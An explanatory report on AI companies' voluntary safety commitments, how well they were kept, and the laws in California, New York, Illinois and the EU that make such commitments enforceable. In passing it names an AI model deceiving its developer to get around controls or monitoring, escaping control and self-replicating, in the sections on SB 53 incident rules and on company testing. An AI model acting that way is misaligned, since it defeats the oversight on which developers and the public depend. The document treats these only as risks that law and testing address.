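# How AI companies' public safety commitments change when they become legally enforceable

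## What did AI companies promise, and what could make a promise binding?

AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. They cover how a company will test its models, protect them from theft and decide whether to release them. Companies began making these promises to governments in 2023, before any US or European law required them to. A promise that no law required a company to make is called a voluntary commitment.

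Governments negotiated two sets of commitments with AI companies, one at the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies also published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. In 2025 legislators began to turn some of these commitments and policies into law, so a company could now face a penalty for ignoring a policy it had written voluntarily.

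### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself;
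2. work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
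7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as a promise to publish a report with a new model. It is much harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritise" research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the vague wording and points out that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

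The promises were also limited in scope. Where the July text refers to particular models, it covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company that always trails the leader could keep releasing models without those promises ever applying. Wang and colleagues note that in September 2023 the White House changed the point of comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

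The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments, which by their own terms still apply wherever no regulation has replaced them.

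### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further and deal mainly with severe risks. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024 at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. The text, published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also undertook, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place.

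The same text gives companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The signatories also wrote that their approaches might evolve, and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them. A company could therefore substantially rewrite its framework and still argue that it was keeping its word, as long as it published and explained the changes.

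MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more companies, two of them Chinese, had signed just before the Paris summit. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes domestic safety commitments that seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance.

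| Commitments | Date of signing | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
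| Seoul | February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies appear on both lists.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

Safety frameworks predate the companies' promise in Seoul to write them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program would be ASL-1, and Anthropic classified its own models of the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to act and replicate on their own. Each higher level requires stricter security and stricter controls on use,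 and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company may update the policy. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stated safeguards. All twelve companies had signed the Seoul text, promising "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks cannot be contained. But only nine frameworks give conditions for halting deployment, eight give conditions for halting development, and six give both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The frameworks of Amazon, Naver and xAI give halting conditions only for deployment, those of Magic and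 Nvidia only for development, and Cohere's for neither.

Five leading developers later published or updated fuller versions of their frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

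### From threshold to decision: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a framework works in practice. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. According to the same report, Anthropic must apply stricter safeguards if a model has crossed the threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

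Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and published the results in the model's system card, a report issued with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without the model and 63% with it, or 2.53 times as high.

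Anthropic considered an improvement of up to 2.8 times an acceptable risk and one of 5 times or more a significant added risk, so the model fell just inside the acceptable range on this test. However, the groups were small, and every participant made at least one error that would have made the plan fail. On one long virology task, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 ability. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3.

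To limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It also monitored use after the fact and paid outsiders to find ways around the defences. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the system.

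Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard as a precaution, and reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise said that Anthropic was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

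Outside experts took part in the testing, but Anthropic set the threshold and the marks, and weighed the mixed results. It used that discretion cautiously here. A company in more of a hurry could have cited the figure of 2.8 and applied the lower standard, and the policy gave no outsider the power to overrule that decision.

### How a public promise can gain legal force

There are five main routes.

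- A statute can require a company to follow its own policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they do not, as lawyers explain in Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).
- Deception law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, act against a material statement that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, a standard that the agency restated for AI products in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. Another law firm's article, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, makes the case that this power reaches the White House commitments,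 because the FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on transferring Europeans' data.
- Under securities law, shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can take a company to court over false or misleading statements that matter to investors. Courts reject claims based on puffery, meaning statements so vague or promotional that nobody could reasonably rely on them.
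- If a company writes a promise into a contract with a customer or a government, the other party can sue when the company breaks it. Members of the public usually cannot, since a contract generally gives rights only to the parties who made it.
- A company can put a safety purpose in its charter, the founding document that governs its directors, or accept conditions in an agreement with a regulator. Who can enforce a charter depends on its wording and on state law, while a regulator can generally go to court over an agreement made with it.

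The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not fit neatly under any of these. Signing it is voluntary. But as Zhang and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models whether they sign or not, and signing is one way to show compliance. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

### When is a promise binding?

Whether a promise is binding depends on more than legal force, because a company may honour a promise that no court would enforce, and a power to enforce one may go unused for years. For comparing these promises, a commitment counts as binding if someone other than the company can enforce it, or if the company kept it when doing so required a sacrifice and abandoning it was hard.

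The voluntary promises do badly on enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, credits the developers with investing more in safety than any law required. But it rates their voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures, because the companies can revise them unilaterally and don't have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. In 2023 Anthropic called its ASL-3 commitments "difficult, binding constraints". It meant that they would limit what the company could do, and perhaps they would, but nobody outside Anthropic could enforce them.

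A company that abandons a promise may face a fine or a lawsuit, but it may also lose customers, anger its staff or have to go through an awkward internal procedure. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it said that any change would need approval from its board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to help oversee the company. This requirement is a real constraint, but not a strong one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Anthropic had said from the start that it would define the higher safety levels later, which required revising the document, so the number of versions alone does not show that the promises grew weaker.

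Whether a company keeps a promise when doing so is a burden is the most revealing question and the hardest to answer, because most promises demand little most of the time. For Claude Opus 4, the burden was moderate. The classifiers used extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, and the security work took considerable effort. But the safeguards were ready at launch, so Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model. This is decent evidence that the company would spend money and effort on safeguards, but little evidence about whether it would hold back a finished model while a rival released one.

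A company can keep a promise without changing its behavior, because companies tend to promise what they already do. Lawyers at Kelley Drye conceded that some of the White House commitments reflected practices already common among the signatories. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its ASL-2 measures represented its current standards and overlapped substantially with what it had told the White House two months earlier. A perfect record on those measures would show that Anthropic was consistent, but not that the promise had any effect. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments include public reporting, partly to establish whether companies act differently than they would have without the commitments.

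Without such reporting, the remaining evidence is what the company did before it made the promise, what similar companies did without making one, and any occasion when the company acted against its commercial interest. Comparisons between companies can mislead because the companies most willing to sign may already have been the most cautious. The ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence of change than the ASL-2 ones because Anthropic had to build protections that it did not have when it made the promise. It might have built them anyway, since it wrote the policy out of concern about these risks. Conversely, a company that breaks its word by building only six of ten promised safeguards may still have built more than it would have without the promise.

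## How well were the promises kept before any law enforced them?

The White House had set up no monitoring of its commitments, so outsiders had to check them. Wang and colleagues did so most thoroughly. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text. One indicator, for instance, is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

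The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
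| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the September 2023 group had more than 15 months to act, so a lack of time does not excuse those companies. The top six companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and the commitments suited them. Some of the other signatories largely do not develop their own models, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it made sense to ask those companies for stronger protection of model weights.

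The results also varied widely from one commitment to another.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar tools | 92% |
| Public reports on new models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

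The 92% average for watermarking is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and automatically received full marks. This added 13 percentage points to each of those companies' total scores. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Wang and colleagues report that companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, with 11 at zero. Their detailed score tables imply an average of 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ only because Palantir has full marks in the tables and zero in the text. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment either way.

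### What the scores cannot show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so in private. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on model reports, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, but it shows that outsiders had little basis for believing the weights were protected.

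Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewards for finding flaws, because a reward cannot attract reports unless people know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero. But the scoring was strict here too. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit for a reward programme it had counted towards the commitment, because the company did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

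The scores can also be too generous, since they rely on what companies wrote about themselves and leave out press reports and leaks. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

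The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that did not sign. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

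Eight of the companies published accounts of their own progress, which varied in quality. Anthropic listed each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting, not sharing. Outsiders who wanted more information had to ask the companies for it. For example, emails released by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, include a December 2024 request to Amazon's press office for a statement on its progress.

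### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 signatories have published one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frontier AI safety policies before they signed the commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list shows which other signatories later published one and which did not.

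| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something short of one | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published none | 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

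The timing suggests that the deadline led many companies to publish their frameworks when they did. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned expert review, the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR (2025) had already counted twelve that March, so at least seven companies must have published in the first three months of the year, around the Paris summit.

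After that the count stopped rising, and companies that had missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that eight signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

Mistral, which received the lowest grade in the institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a reasonable point about who controls a model after release, but it does not explain why Mistral lacks the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta wrote one while it was releasing open-weight models.

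A company without a published framework may still be addressing severe risks, but the Seoul signatories promised to publish one. DeepSeek, which signed the Chinese industry commitments but not the Seoul ones, has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without disclosing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Publishing a document was only part of what the signatories had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the commitments, concluded just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every component. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta and xAI had published something by then. The Seoul text also called for risk thresholds, but the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia contain no capability thresholds. METR also found that Cohere's framework covered risks such as malware, insecure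 code and discriminatory outputs but contained little about catastrophes. A strict reader could therefore count nine companies as compliant.

The twelve documents are weaker still by the standards of other dangerous industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores don't measure compliance, because no company promised in Seoul to meet the standards of those industries. The more relevant finding is that companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", so an outsider cannot determine whether they have kept their commitments. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion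 would score 51%, so the companies could have avoided much of the vagueness.

Companies have taken longer to carry out their frameworks than to write them. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey. By July 2026, all of these companies except xAI had weakened their promises to pause.

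### Three promises put to the test

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to using the promised 20%.

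Several US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied publicly in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. If that is what the pledge meant, OpenAI did not break it by failing to supply one team. But "safety efforts" is a much broader category than the research OpenAI had described in 2023, and could include routine product work that it would have done anyway. Altman did not say how much computing power OpenAI had used for safety so far. The original pledge also did not specify whether OpenAI had to provide the 20% evenly over the four years, which end in July 2027, or could provide most of it near the end. Fortune's reporting is good evidence that the team did not get what it expected, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company is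 keeping the promise as Altman restated it without seeing its internal accounts.

Google had promised the White House a public report on each significant new model, but whether it kept that promise for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on when the report was due. Google released the model, which it called its most intelligent, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, before general availability, and a longer one later that month.

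By then the public had been using the model for weeks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing a report after a release, so Google could argue that it had complied with the wording. That argument is weak given the purpose of a safety report, which is most useful when people first get access to a model and are deciding whether and how to use it.

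When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The July 2023 promises applied only to models above the "current industry frontier", and OpenAI already had stronger models on the market. If "current" means at the time of each release, OpenAI did not have to publish a report. If it means July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most powerful models available, OpenAI probably did, because GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4. The text supports either reading, and no court or regulator was responsible for deciding between them.

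### Precision, cost and outside checks

The difficulty of keeping each promise explains much of this record. For example, Wang and colleagues split the commitment on sharing information into steps of increasing difficulty. All 16 companies had joined a suitable forum, which took little more than membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Nine shared safety information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that gave the institute access to their models for testing.

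Precise promises made failures visible and forced companies to explain themselves, but they did not guarantee good conduct. OpenAI's 20% was the most exact number in any of these pledges, and it is also one of the most disputed. Google and OpenAI had to argue about what "experimental" and "frontier" meant. No company has had to defend its record on the vaguer promise of "empowering" its trust and safety teams, although Wang and colleagues found adequate evidence of this at only two of the 16 companies.

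Making a promise precise helped most when outsiders could see whether the company had kept it. Anyone can check whether a model card or a safety framework exists, and Google published its card three weeks after journalists and researchers could see that it was missing. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's allocation of computing power in the same way, and that dispute ended with OpenAI restating its promise. Even when outsiders could check, some companies did not comply, and eight have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

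These explanations are difficult to separate because the expensive promises also tended to be the hardest to check. Publication also varied by type of company. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum in Wang and colleagues' study published a Seoul framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. A law that applies only to the largest developers therefore mostly covers companies that had already published frameworks, so even if all of them publish one under the law, that alone will not show that the law changed their conduct.

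## What do the new laws turn into a legal duty?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as stricter. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, whereas SB 53 relies on the safety frameworks that companies had begun to write for themselves.

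AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the statute's full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them gave the public enough information.

### Which companies and risks does SB 53 cover?

A company's duties depend on how much computing it uses to train a model and how much revenue it has. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the act's penalty clause names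 only large frontier developers.

A fixed computing-power threshold avoids disputes like the one over whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model. But if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the act will not cover them. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, and the legislature can then decide whether to do so.

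The act deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
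- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Much of what companies promised the White House, such as research on bias and privacy, is therefore outside SB 53.

### The company writes the rules and the law makes it follow them

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally.

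The act leaves each company to decide what thresholds to set, what safeguards to use and whether to hold back a dangerous model. It then makes those decisions legal duties by requiring the company to "comply with" them.

Suppose two companies each release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with the same weak safeguards. The first company promised in its framework not to release such a model until its safeguards had withstood attacks by outside testers. The second promised only to consider further safeguards "as appropriate", the kind of vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised. The first company has broken California law, but the second probably has not, even though both did the same thing.

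The list of subjects does set a minimum. A company whose framework has no capability thresholds, such as Cohere, Naver or Nvidia, would now have to explain how it defines and assesses them if it met both size tests. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

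A company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to review the framework at least once a year, and to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act does not require anyone to approve the change, forbid weaker promises, or set a standard for the justification. A company that expects to miss a commitment can therefore rewrite it first, as it could under the Seoul commitments. SB 53 mainly adds a deadline and a penalty. It may also make a company's internal procedures enforceable. For example, if a framework requires the board to approve any change, a company that skips this step has failed to comply with its own framework.

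### Model reports and public statements

SB 53 sets a firmer deadline for reporting on a new model. A company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report.

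Under this rule, Google would have found it much harder to defend publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks after releasing the model. The act exempts giving a model to outsiders primarily so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A company could try to argue that an "experimental" release qualifies, though this would be difficult if anyone could use the model. The company's own framework also explains how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

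Companies can remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

The act also prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

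This exception applies only to statements. If a company mistakenly but reasonably announces that it has followed its framework, the exception may excuse the announcement, but the act contains no good-faith defence for failing to follow the framework.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts even if no one is injured, provided the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

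The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

No agency has a duty to inspect whether companies follow their frameworks, so evidence of a violation may have to come from employees. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection does not extend to reports made to journalists or outside evaluators. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

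Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes a report monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Otherwise, only the Attorney General can enforce the act's rules on frameworks, statements and incidents. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The act does not specify how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long-running failure is uncertain.

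### How do the other laws differ?

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law. The EU's approach differs more from California's.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can sue or fine | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company, on ten required subjects | No routine inspection | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | $1 million per violation |
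| New York RAISE Act | The company, on the same subjects | A state office collects filings and can require more reporting | Attorney General; the office over missing filings | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company, on the same subjects | An independent auditor, every year | Attorney General; a state agency over missing filings | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
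| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU law and the code set duties; the company sets its own risk tiers | The EU's AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the original text with text from California's law.

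The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording could help the Attorney General challenge a vague framework, though no court has yet ruled on it. Companies must also report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

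Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs, before they can develop or operate a frontier model in New York. An office in the Department of Financial Services collects these statements. It can make rules and add reporting or publication requirements, so the state can demand more information without passing another law. Unlike California's act, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

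#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). California will already require large developers to have a framework by then, so the audit is the more important addition.

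The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

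Audits could help with promises that outsiders cannot easily check, such as protecting model weights, because an auditor can examine a company's defences without making them public. But the company chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking and copying, and the act guarantees the Attorney General only a redacted report. The auditor also checks only whether the company complies with the law and its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

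#### The European Union

EU law leaves less of the content up to companies than the state laws do. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which gives companies a detailed way to comply. Its safety rules are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

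Every company that follows this chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before continuing and, where necessary, withhold or withdraw the model.

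This resembles the pause commitment that companies made in Seoul, and none of the three state laws has an equivalent. The company still defines its own tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it must justify those decisions to a regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval and normally receives a detailed report on each model by the time of release. The public may see less than in California, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

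The code also covers more incidents. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights falls under the five-day rule even if nobody is hurt.

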